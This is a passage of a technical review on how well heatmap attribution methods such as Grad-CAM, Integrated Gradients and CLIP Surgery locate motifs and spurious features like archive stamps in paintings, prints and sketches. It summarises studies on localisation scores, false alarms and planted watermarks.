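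The researchers also drew a box around everything Grad-CAM highlighted and compared it with a box around the whole saint. The average IoU was 0.55, and 61% of the boxes had an IoU above 0.5. However, they made these boxes only for paintings on which all four methods already overlapped reasonably well with the hand-drawn boxes. The figures therefore probably overstate how well Grad-CAM would do on an arbitrary painting, and they are for whole saints, which are much larger targets than an archive stamp.

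Another measure, which the researchers call irrelevant attention, is the share of the highlighted area that falls outside every box. In Titian's *Madonna with Child and Infant St. John surrounded by Angels*, Grad-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++ highlighted parts of the frame. This counts as an error in a study of attributes, but for a museum looking for spurious features, the highlighted frame could be the most useful part of the map. Choosing the method with the least irrelevant attention could mean choosing one that doesn't highlight such features.

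Some areas outside the boxes contained genuine attributes missing from the researchers' list. The maps highlighted an hourglass in Dürer's *Saint Jerome*, a bird in a portrait of François I as John the Baptist, and the outdoor setting in a landscape with Jerome. The researchers knew that the wilderness was one of Jerome's symbols but had left it out because it was hard to put in a box. These examples come close to finding unnamed features in art, since nobody had told the software to look for an hourglass. But someone who knew the iconography still had to recognise what the maps highlighted, and all three features were legitimate rather than spurious.

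The maps consistently failed in two situations. They merged attributes that were close together, such as Saint Peter's bushy hair and beard, into one region. They also missed large, generic attributes, such as a plain robe, or highlighted only small details of them. Saint Dominic's habit was easier because it changes sharply from black to white.

*Proposals Generation for Weakly Supervised Object Detection in Artwork Images* describes an object detector trained on regions derived from activation maps. In complex scenes, the detector focused on the saints and their attributes, while the original maps tended to spread over the whole picture. The detector still confused figures when Mary appeared with other saints, which the researchers attribute to imprecise boxes in its training data. Errors in the maps can therefore carry over into anything built from them.

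### Seven methods on CLIP

In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (February 2026), Stefanie Schneider tested whether CLIP heatmaps could locate motifs when the model had no further training on art. She used the test images from two collections of Christian paintings, ArtDL (3,793 boxes in 59 classes) and IconArt (4,931 boxes in 10 classes).

Schneider's seven methods are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM, gScoreCAM, LeGrad and CLIP Surgery. LayerCAM, which is related to Grad-CAM, uses intermediate layers to preserve more detail. gScoreCAM speeds up ScoreCAM by testing only about 300 of the model's 3,072 channels. CLIP Surgery uses no gradients. It changes two parts of CLIP's calculation as the model processes the picture, to remove noise from the map. Schneider describes its maps as approximations of the model's attention. A museum investigating CLIP itself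 would need to remember that these maps come from an altered calculation.

The software drew the tightest box around the largest connected region of each map and compared it with the hand-drawn box. If $b_n$ is the software's box for case $n$, $B_n$ is the hand-drawn one and $\delta$ is the required overlap, then

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(b_n, B_n) \ge \delta\big],$$

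which is the share of cases in which the overlap is large enough. The table shows the results for a required IoU of 0.30. Small objects are those that fill less than 1% of the image.

| Method | ArtDL, all | ArtDL, small | IconArt, all | IconArt, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3% | 20.7% | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| LeGrad | 43.8% | 17.8% | 27.2% | 8.5% |
| gScoreCAM | 38.2% | 8.9% | 23.4% | 6.8% |
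| ScoreCAM | 35.6% | 6.7% | 24.1% | 4.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| LayerCAM | 24.8% | 5.8% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.2% | 4.0% | 15.8% | 2.8% |

CLIP Surgery located large objects much more often than small ones. It found 74.9% of the large objects in ArtDL and 66.2% of those in IconArt. At the stricter IoU of 0.50, its results for small objects fell to 7.2% on ArtDL and 2.2% on IconArt. Small objects make up 46.3% of IconArt's boxes but only 19.0% of ArtDL's, which explains part of the gap between the collections.

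The overlap rule is stricter than the museum needs, so these figures may understate how well the maps would help someone find a small stamp. Suppose the stamp fills 100 by 100 pixels of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel scan, or 1% of the area. If the map produces a box of 200 by 200 pixels with the stamp inside it, the IoU is 10,000 divided by 40,000, or 0.25. This counts as a failure, although a person looking at the highlighted area would see the stamp at once.

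In other ways, the test was easier than the museum's task. Every map came from a prompt that named its target, such as "Saint Sebastian". Schneider also chose each method's best threshold afterwards, which a museum can't do for a feature it hasn't found yet. The study measures how well the methods locate known motifs in art, but it doesn't test whether they can reveal unnamed ones.

Grad-CAM's scores on paintings depend heavily on the test, so neither the 2021 study's figure nor Schneider's is a general score. Grad-CAM passed an IoU of 0.5 for 61% of the boxes around whole saints in the 2021 study, but for only 7.0% of the ArtDL boxes in Schneider's. The 2021 study used larger targets, preselected paintings and a classifier trained on saints. Its best results also came from thresholds of 0.05 to 0.1, while Schneider tried none below 0.2.

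Schneider also asked 33 students from two German universities to judge the maps. Most had basic knowledge of art history. They saw seven artworks, each with two targets, such as "snake" and "arm outstretched" for Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*. For each target, they marked the regions they considered relevant and ranked the seven maps by how well each matched those regions. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM received the best average ranks, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM the worst.

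Kendall's W measures agreement among the participants, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.83 for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* and 0.71 for the snake, but low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres. The group was small and Schneider had to estimate some missing ranks, so the study is better evidence for the broad ordering of the methods than for differences between those ranked close together.

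A high rank means a map highlighted what people expected. If CLIP had recognised a snake by something in the painting's margin, a map that accurately highlighted the margin would have received a poor rank. The rankings are therefore useful for choosing readable maps, but they could mislead someone looking for spurious features.

### Did the map fail, or the model?

When a heatmap misses a motif, the attribution method may have failed to show something the model represents, or the model may not represent the motif at all. The difference matters to the museum because the model may still rely on a stamp that the method missed, but there is nothing to repair if the model never learned to detect the stamp.

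Schneider's results provide some evidence for separating failures of the map from failures of the model. Six of her methods used the same CLIP model, so if CLIP Surgery locates a motif and Grad-CAM doesn't, the model presumably contains some information about the motif. CLIP Surgery's score on ArtDL was almost twice Grad-CAM's, so many of Grad-CAM's failures there are probably failures of the map.

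LeGrad located "baby Jesus" in 76.8% of cases, compared with 48.2% for CLIP Surgery. But LeGrad used a different version of CLIP, so either the method or the model could explain the difference.

The prompt "thief" is a more likely case of the model failing. In Antonello da Messina's painting of the Crucifixion, two thieves hang beside Christ. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM highlighted both only weakly, and LeGrad highlighted just the feet of one. Schneider infers that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief that carries over to this scene. She argues that Crucifixions are uncommon in its training data and that the word could equally refer to a masked burglar. Her inference is plausible, but weak maps from several methods don't prove it, since the methods could share a weakness. A more direct check would test whether CLIP gives higher "thief" scores to Crucifixions that include the thieves than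 to those that don't.

Sometimes the reference annotations are at fault. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked Mary Magdalene and another mourner as the Virgin Mary. In the Ingres painting, the prompt "left foot" could refer to Oedipus's foot, the Sphinx's, or a severed one at the bottom of the canvas. A map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not obviously wrong.

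The ArtDL classifier found only 34.6% of the paintings of Saint Paul. He was hard to recognize because, as Milani and Fraternali point out, he usually looks like an ordinary bearded man and carries his identifying sword in very few paintings. Attribution methods cannot highlight the sword in paintings that don't show it.

### Portrait prints and their engravers

In *Automatic Classification of Portraits*, Diem and Mandl (2023) worked with prints, which are closer to the museum's collection than paintings are. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer to recognise which of ten artists made a printed portrait, using 1,120 training images from the Herzog August Library in Wolfenbüttel. The transformer was right on 87.1% of the test images and the convolutional network on 46.1%.

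The researchers used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network. In its middle layers, the maps highlighted parts of the clothes, the background and the printed border around the portrait, and in later layers they highlighted much the same areas. The researchers used attention maps for the transformer. These highlighted almost everything around the sitter in an early layer, but almost exclusively the sitter near the end.

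Diem and Mandl suggest that the background matters because the marks left by a printing technique are easiest to see there. Technique is a strong clue to the artist in this collection, where all the wood engravings are by Tobias Stimmer and nearly all the mezzotints are by Georg Fennitzer.

| Technique | Prints | Convolutional network correct | Transformer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood engraving | 155 | 93.6% | 100% |
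| Mezzotint | 447 | 81.7% | 96.9% |
| Etching | 244 | 55.3% | 97.5% |
| Copper engraving | 1,503 | 42.8% | 90.2% |

These figures cover the whole collection, including the training images, so they are probably too high. The pattern is consistent with the convolutional network relying on technique, but Stimmer's prints could also be easy to recognise because he worked more than a century before most of the others. The border could be another real clue, since printers often reused frames and common objects to save time and money.

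The experiment changed the model and the heatmap method together, so it doesn't establish that the transformer relies on people while the convolutional network relies on printing marks. Unlike Grad-CAM maps, attention maps aren't calculated from the score for a particular artist. Schneider left attention-based methods out of her comparison because earlier research had found only a weak connection between attention weights and a model's decisions. Running the same attribution method on both models would make the comparison between them much more convincing. The convolutional network also misclassified more than half of the test images, so its maps partly show how a poor classifier works.

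### Features spread over the whole image

The marks of a printing technique extend across both the subject and the background, as do brushwork, paper tone and many aspects of style. IoU and the mass and rank measures therefore don't work for these features. Heatmaps have trouble with them even when nobody is measuring overlap.

One reason is that a heatmap shows how concentrated a contribution is, not its total size. Suppose a method divides the "Jerome" score among 50,000 pixels. The paper's tone contributes 3 points, spread evenly over all of them, and the stamp contributes 1 point, spread evenly over 250. Each pixel gets 0.00006 points for paper tone, and each stamp pixel gets another 0.004, about 67 times as much. The stamp would look bright on the map and the paper would look blank, although the paper contributed three times as much to the score.

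If the model used only the paper tone, rescaling could also create a hot spot on a map that should be flat. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues stretched every map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. If the original values all lay between 0.50 and 0.52, this would turn tiny variations into bright and dark regions.

Fanelli and colleagues provide the best evidence of how maps for such features look on real paintings. They used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that describes pictures in words, and computed a separate heatmap for each token (a word or part of a word) it produced. The method, Token Activation Map, first measures how strongly each patch of the picture matches the token. It then estimates how much of that map is left over from earlier words and subtracts it. Without this step, the map for "rider" might also highlight the horse if the model had just mentioned one.

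The researchers obtained 12,878 phrases about 1,000 popular paintings, and another language model sorted the phrases by type. To measure how widely each map was spread, they treated its values as shares $p_i$ of a total and calculated the normalised entropy over its $N$ patches:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

This is 0 if a single patch has all the activation and 1 if all patches have the same amount.

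| Type of phrase | Example | Entropy | Share in the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named figure | "Madonna" | 0.949 | 31.2% |
| Visible object | "woman" | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| Title, artist or date | "Leonardo da Vinci" | 0.960 | 28.2% |
| Style | "loose brushwork" | 0.965 | 26.4% |
| Mood | "serene" | 0.968 | 25.9% |

The order is as expected, and it held when the researchers compared phrases of the same length, but the differences are small. On a grid of 1,000 patches, activation spread evenly over about 72% of the picture would have an entropy of 0.953, and spreading it over about 80% would give 0.968. Even the maps for objects were very diffuse by this measure, so someone looking at a single map might not be able to tell whether it was for an object or a style.

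A diffuse map is also ambiguous about the model, which may have taken evidence from the whole canvas, or taken little from the picture and mostly continued its own text. When the model named an artist, it was right about 82% of the time, compared with 28% for titles. Neither the spread of the map nor its strength separated right answers from wrong ones. The share of the evidence that came from the picture rather than the preceding text averaged 0.93 for correct artists and 0.85 for wrong ones, but Fanelli and colleagues consider this too weak to identify mistakes reliably.

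The user doesn't have to supply any words for these maps, but the model could produce a map for the archive stamp only after its output mentioned the stamp.

The maps were also fairly imprecise for ordinary objects. Where SAM 3 returned a mask, its average IoU with the token map was 0.23 for objects and 0.19 for named figures. Both systems made mistakes. In Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, the map for "Christ Child" concentrated on the child, but SAM 3 also selected the two cherubs below.

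When a feature is spread across an image, splitting the model's activations into concepts may be more useful than trying to locate the feature. Fanelli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Limpijankit and colleagues that did this for models predicting artistic style. Art historians judged 73% of the concepts coherent. Such a concept might pick out the black-and-white scans in ArtDL, even if its heatmap were completely flat.

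### Strokes instead of pixels

Most of a sketch is blank paper, but a pixel map still assigns a gradient to every blank pixel. These gradients measure how the model's output would change if the blank paper changed, so they can fill the map with values unrelated to anything the artist drew.

Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, therefore assign scores to strokes. Their method needs a digital sketch stored as a list of pen positions, with a record of when the pen touched the surface. A stroke is everything drawn between putting the pen down and lifting it. The software draws each stroke as a separate picture and adds the pictures together to recreate the sketch. In effect, it then adds up the gradients along each stroke:

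$$A_i = \sum_p \omega_i(p)\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_p}$$

Here $\omega_i(p)$ is 1 if pixel $p$ lies on stroke $i$ and 0 otherwise, so gradients on blank paper don't count. Each stroke, such as a whisker or the outline of an ear, gets one number, which is easier to interpret than scattered pixels.

Summing the gradients of a stroke's pixels tends to give longer strokes higher scores. For example, an outline of 200 pixels with a gradient of 0.01 each scores 2, while a whisker of 10 pixels with a gradient of 0.1 each scores only 1, even though each whisker pixel has ten times the effect.

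A finer version, called partial stroke-level attribution, scores individual pen positions. Ordinary drawing software either colours a pixel or leaves it blank, so there is no gradual change from which to calculate a gradient for the pen's position. The researchers replace this with a soft line whose intensity depends on $d_p$, the distance from pixel $p$ to the nearest drawn segment:

$$x_p = \sigma(2 - 5d_p)$$

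The function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The intensity is 0.88 on the line, 0.5 at a distance of 0.4, and 0.05 at a distance of 1. Moving a pen position slightly now changes the nearby pixels slightly, and the software can calculate how this affects the model's score.

In one of several tests of the scores, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues removed low-scoring strokes from sketches of shoes and used a retrieval model to find the matching photograph. The model ranked the right photograph first 36.1% of the time, up from 33.4%. However, the scores measured how much each stroke helped the sketch match that photograph, so deciding which strokes to remove required knowing the correct answer.

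In another experiment, they removed one very short stroke from each sketch to try to make a classifier fail. On TU-Berlin, a collection of sketches in 250 categories, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.5%, and to 68.5% when they could remove slightly longer strokes. According to their formula, they chose the stroke whose removal increased the model's error most, so the result shows that a tiny stroke can matter but is weaker evidence that the gradient scores would have identified that stroke.

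They also showed sets of four sketches with stroke scores to seven people with a background in AI research, and asked them which sketch the classifier had recognised correctly. The participants chose the right sketch 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is encouraging, but some sketches are clearer than others, so the participants might have done fairly well without the scores.

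This method would be difficult to apply to the museum's engravings because a scan doesn't record the order or boundaries of the engraver's lines. Software would have to reconstruct them from dense, crossing hatching. A reconstruction that traced only the engraver's lines would leave out the archive stamp.

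## False alarms and missed features

The studies of paintings and prints mostly compared heatmaps with what people expected to see, because nobody knew which features the models used. Other researchers avoided this problem by planting a feature in the training images and checking whether the model learned it, though they used photographs and X-rays rather than art. They found that a heatmap can highlight a conspicuous mark that the model doesn't use, or look normal even though the model relies on something it shouldn't.

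### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent logo near the top. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the logo, so it did not predict which animal was shown. The third version had no logos. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

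They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training pictures | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

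The confounded networks did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned to use it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all the test sets.

The researchers then made heatmaps of every test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They used Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a close relative of Integrated Gradients) and Deconvolution, which sends a signal back through the network and drops its negative parts at each layer. To score a map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

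$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

Here $|a_i|$ is the absolute value of pixel $i$'s score, averaged over the three colours. $W$ is the set of $D_w$ watermark pixels, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 1 means watermark pixels are no more important than average. The watermark covered 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means it received about 24% of the total importance.

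The table shows the average RIW for cat pictures. The results for dogs were similar.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Confounded training, watermark absent from test picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
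| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |

The first column is only slightly higher than the second. It would be much higher if the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%.

That last figure compares only the confounded and balanced networks. With all three groups included, training explained 8% to 31% of the variation, but this doesn't help anyone find spurious features, because the watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

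Some of that importance may be real. Adding watermarks at random to the test pictures lowered the AUROC of these networks from 0.90 to 0.87, so the unfamiliar mark affected their outputs. The balanced networks are a fairer test of false alarms. Their AUROC was the same whether the watermarks were mostly on dogs or evenly distributed, which suggests that the mark didn't shift their scores towards either class on average. They could still have used the mark as a suppressor, to discount the logo where it covered part of an animal. Clark and colleagues didn't report how much each picture's score changed when the watermark was added, which would have shown more directly whether the highlighting was wrong.

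### Edges and brightness

Clark and colleagues think the maps highlighted the watermark because it was visually conspicuous. To test this, they compared the maps with the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that does not use the network. For each pixel, the filter adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero in flat areas and large where brightness changes abruptly. On the watermarked cat pictures, the filter had an RIW of 1.79, compared with 1.72 for Integrated Gradients on the balanced networks. The maps also looked similar to the filtered pictures.

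The researchers then repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still highlighted the watermark. But Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks.

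This may be because Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. A bright watermark pixel with a value of 0.9 and an average gradient of 0.5 gets a score of 0.45. After the reversal, its value is 0.1 and an equivalent network would have a gradient of −0.5, so the score is −0.05. The pixel has the same effect on the network, but its score is a ninth of the size. For the confounded networks, which did use the watermark, changing how pixel values were stored was enough to turn a correct highlight into a missed feature.

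A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. The images were stored as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on a balanced test set.

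In this collection, unusually dark pictures were as informative as unusually light ones, so a heatmap that tracked information should have given the lightness channel more importance in both cases. But for every method except Deconvolution, the channel's importance rose in lightened pictures and fell in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution came closer to the expected pattern. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and light pictures for the confounded networks, and showed no noticeable difference for the others.

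If the archive's scanner made its prints of Jerome darker than the others, most of these methods might give less importance to darkness, even though it identified those prints.

However, conspicuousness can't explain every heatmap. In the rendered CLEVR-XAI scenes, LRP put 85% of its relevance on the object in the question, although the other objects had equally sharp edges. An edge filter would produce the same map for every question about a scene. But on other synthetic images, Clark et al. (2024) found in *XAI-TRIS* that popular methods often did not do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, and that they gave importance to features with no statistical relationship to the answer.

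The watermark study also used only one type of small network and ran the methods at their default settings. It didn't test Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network and might follow edges less closely.

### Does ignoring the sign matter?

RIW treats evidence for a class and evidence against it as equally important. Clark and colleagues did this to measure importance without regard to a particular class, but it could hide a real difference between the networks.

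Suppose a watermark has four pixels. A confounded network might give them scores of +2, +2, +2 and +2 for "dog", while a balanced network gives them +2, −2, +2 and −2. Ignoring the signs, the average is 2 for both networks, but with the signs it is 2 for the confounded network and 0 for the balanced one. A red and blue heatmap would make this difference obvious.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, raised this objection to an earlier experiment by Adebayo and others, who gradually replaced the learned weights of a network for handwritten digits with random ones. The Integrated Gradients maps barely seemed to change. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed close to 1, where 1 means that two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

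Sundararajan and Taly found two reasons for this. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels score zero in every map. The shared zeros raise the rank correlation even if the other scores have little in common. When they counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they counted all the pixels but kept the signs of the scores, it fell to 0. They said the experiment hadn't shown the maps to be untrustworthy, but cautioned that this doesn't make them trustworthy.

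Nobody appears to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues that applies the same test to their watermarks. Their code is public, so someone could recalculate the results with the signs included. If the watermark's scores consistently favoured "dog" in the confounded networks and cancelled out in the balanced ones, the maps would contain more information about training than the 3% figure suggests.

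The objection doesn't help anyone whose software displays only the size of the scores, and it doesn't explain why reversing the colour values made the watermark less important, since the reversal changed the size of the scores as well as their signs. The museum, though, could keep the signs with no extra work. A stamp that counted in favour of "Jerome" on nearly every stamped print would be more suspicious than one whose scores were large but mixed in sign.

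### When nobody knows what to look for

Clark and colleagues knew where the watermark was. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help people who don't know what the spurious feature is. The study is older and tests mostly gradient-based maps, but its question is very close to the museum's.

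The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check that a model had learned the feature, they calculated a spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture without the feature, $x_c$ is the same picture with feature $c$ added, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $j$ is the class that the feature appeared with in training. The spurious score is the probability that adding the feature changes the prediction to $j$. If the museum digitally stamped 200 prints that its model had assigned to other saints, and the model then classified 180 of them as Jerome, the stamp's score would be 0.9.

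Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and class. These cutoffs clearly separate the two groups, but they leave out models in between, such as one in which a stamp changes the prediction only in doubtful cases.

They then compared pairs of heatmaps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. An "ideal map" highlights only the planted feature. The table shows results for the dog photographs with two of the four attribution methods.

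| Measure | Maps compared | Tag, Integrated Gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, Integrated Gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model with the ideal map, feature present | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model with normal model, feature absent | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| False alarm | Normal model with spurious model, feature present | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
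| False alarm, ideal map | Normal model with the ideal map, feature present | 0.77 | 0.81 | not reported | not reported |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.79 for the spurious model and 0.77 for the normal one, so the map was almost no help in telling the two models apart. The gap was larger on the hand X-rays, where the similarities were 0.67 and 0.46.

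The blur is an example of a missed feature, because the models relied on it but their maps had little in common with the ideal map. A blurred background has no noticeable edges, and Adebayo and colleagues describe it as a non-visible signal. The exact figures are uncertain because an appendix table with undefined labels gives much higher values for the blur on hand X-rays.

The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where someone sees only pictures without the feature. A high value means that the faulty model's maps look like those of a sound one. The researchers conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal an unknown tag. The values for guided backpropagation support this, but those for Integrated Gradients are low, so its maps differed between the two models. That difference may not be useful in practice, because maps from two sound models might differ just as much, and someone with only one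 model has nothing to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also looked at ACE, which needs no word list because it divides pictures into segments and groups them into concepts. ACE can only propose a concept that the segmentation isolates. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people and a faulty model

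In the same study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

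SmoothGrad, the heatmap method in this test, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. TCAV uses concept activation vectors. Influence ranking shows the training pictures that affected a prediction most. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
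| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group that wasn't told about the signals clearly rejected the spurious model. Even among the groups that were told, only the TCAV group gave it a median rating below 3, and TCAV requires someone to name the feature first.

The heatmaps were still of some use. People who saw them without a warning gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps may have made some participants hesitate, which would help a museum if it led to further checks. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many people noticed the problem.

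### Forcing a model to use an artefact

A model may ignore a planted feature if the original picture already contains enough evidence to predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this by assigning new labels at random to photographs of two bird species, so that the birds gave no information about the labels. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, noise or a colour shift, to every picture with one of the two labels. Any model that was right much more than half the time had to be using the artefact.

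They trained 100 models, 70 of which were more than 95% accurate. For these models, nearly all the importance should have fallen in the area that the artefact could occupy. None of the five heatmap methods, which included Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which hides different combinations of regions. When the area covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put on average 69% of its importance there, compared with 40% for a random map. This measure also ignores the sign of the scores, but that matters less here because evidence for and against a label should both fall in the same area.

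The maps often did better on pictures with a watermark than on those without one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models detected the watermark and gave the other label by default when it was absent. If so, the models classified unmarked pictures by the missing watermark, which a heatmap has no obvious way to highlight. The museum's model might likewise reject an unstamped Jerome because there is no stamp, while the map shows a faint pattern over his face and robe.

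*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* found missed features in an even simpler setting, using artificial data whose labels followed known logical rules. Every method it analysed missed some of the information needed for classification in at least some scenarios.

Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that must use a known artefact, then checking whether the planned heatmaps reveal it. The museum could shuffle the labels on some of its prints, add an artificial stamp to everything now labelled "Jerome" and train a trial model. If the maps did not highlight that stamp, there would be little reason to trust them to reveal an unknown one. If they did, the museum should still make maps for a model trained with the stamp on half of each class, because a method that highlights every stamp, whether or not the model uses it, would also pass the first test.

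### What a highlighted stamp is worth

False alarms reduce the value of a highlight even when the method rarely misses anything. Suppose the museum thinks there is a 20% chance that its model relies on the stamp. Its maps would highlight the stamp 90% of the time if the model relied on it and 80% of the time if it didn't. Seeing the stamp highlighted raises the probability of reliance to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 22\%.$$

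If the false alarm rate were 10% instead of 80%, the probability would rise to 69%. These numbers are invented, but Clark and colleagues' results for the balanced networks suggest that the false alarm rate for a conspicuous mark could be high.

Looking at more maps may not help. Clark and colleagues calculated the main pattern of variation across the maps of 1,440 watermarked test pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for every method, even when the network had never seen a watermark in training. SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, might therefore put the stamped prints in a group of their own whether or not the model used the stamp. Such a group would be a good reason to intervene on the stamp, but it wouldn't by itself be evidence that the model relies on it.

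Heatmaps can also miss a spurious feature. If the museum checked its maps on prints from a library that stamps nothing, it might see Jerome's lion and hat highlighted on every sheet. The maps could be entirely accurate, since a model that uses both the stamp and the lion can use only the lion when there is no stamp. To confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of pictures that contain the signal, for the class it appeared with in training. Someone who doesn't suspect the stamp can't choose pictures this way, but can at least include prints from every source in the training data.

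### Line drawings

Sketches and engravings may be especially prone to false alarms, because they consist almost entirely of strong edges. For example, if a sketch has a black vertical line, one pixel wide, on white paper, with black stored as 0 and white as 1, the Laplace filter gives the line's pixels a value of 2, the pixels on either side −1 and the rest of the paper 0. If the signs are ignored, the output is the same line with a fainter border.

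If heatmaps of engravings follow edges as closely as Clark and colleagues' heatmaps of photographs did, they would look much like the engravings themselves. They would highlight the lion, the hat and the stamp whether or not the model used them. A curator might take the highlighted lion as a sign that the model had learned the right attribute, when the heatmap would have highlighted any dark outline.

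A faint stamp could be missed for the same reason. If its ink had a value of 0.8 instead of 0, the filter's output for a line of the stamp would be only 0.4, a fifth of its output for a black engraved line. Dense hatching around the stamp would make it even harder to see on the map.

This is an untested inference from experiments on photographs. The nearest evidence comes from Sundararajan and Taly's experiments on handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. Because the black pixels score zero, the digit's shape appears in the Integrated Gradients map even when the network's weights are random. However, the trained network's maps tended to give a whole stroke the same sign, while the random networks' maps broke it into disconnected positive and negative pieces. A digit has only a few strokes, and it isn't clear that this difference would be visible in the crossed lines of an engraving.

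The museum could run an edge filter over each scan and compare the result with the heatmap. Stamps that are much brighter on the heatmap than their edges alone would explain would be worth checking first.

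## Testing whether the model relies on a highlighted region

To find out whether a model uses a highlighted stamp, the museum has to change the stamp and run the model again. It can edit the picture by covering the region, filling it in or pasting it onto other prints, or it can suppress the matching concept inside the model. It can also look for pictures that contain the feature but not the class. In each case, something besides the feature also changes and can affect the output.

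### Covering the region

The simplest test is to cover the stamp with a grey or black patch, as occlusion does. If the "Jerome" score falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar patch rather than the missing stamp. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias and measured it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. A convolutional network can't skip part of a picture, so the removed region always has to be filled with something.

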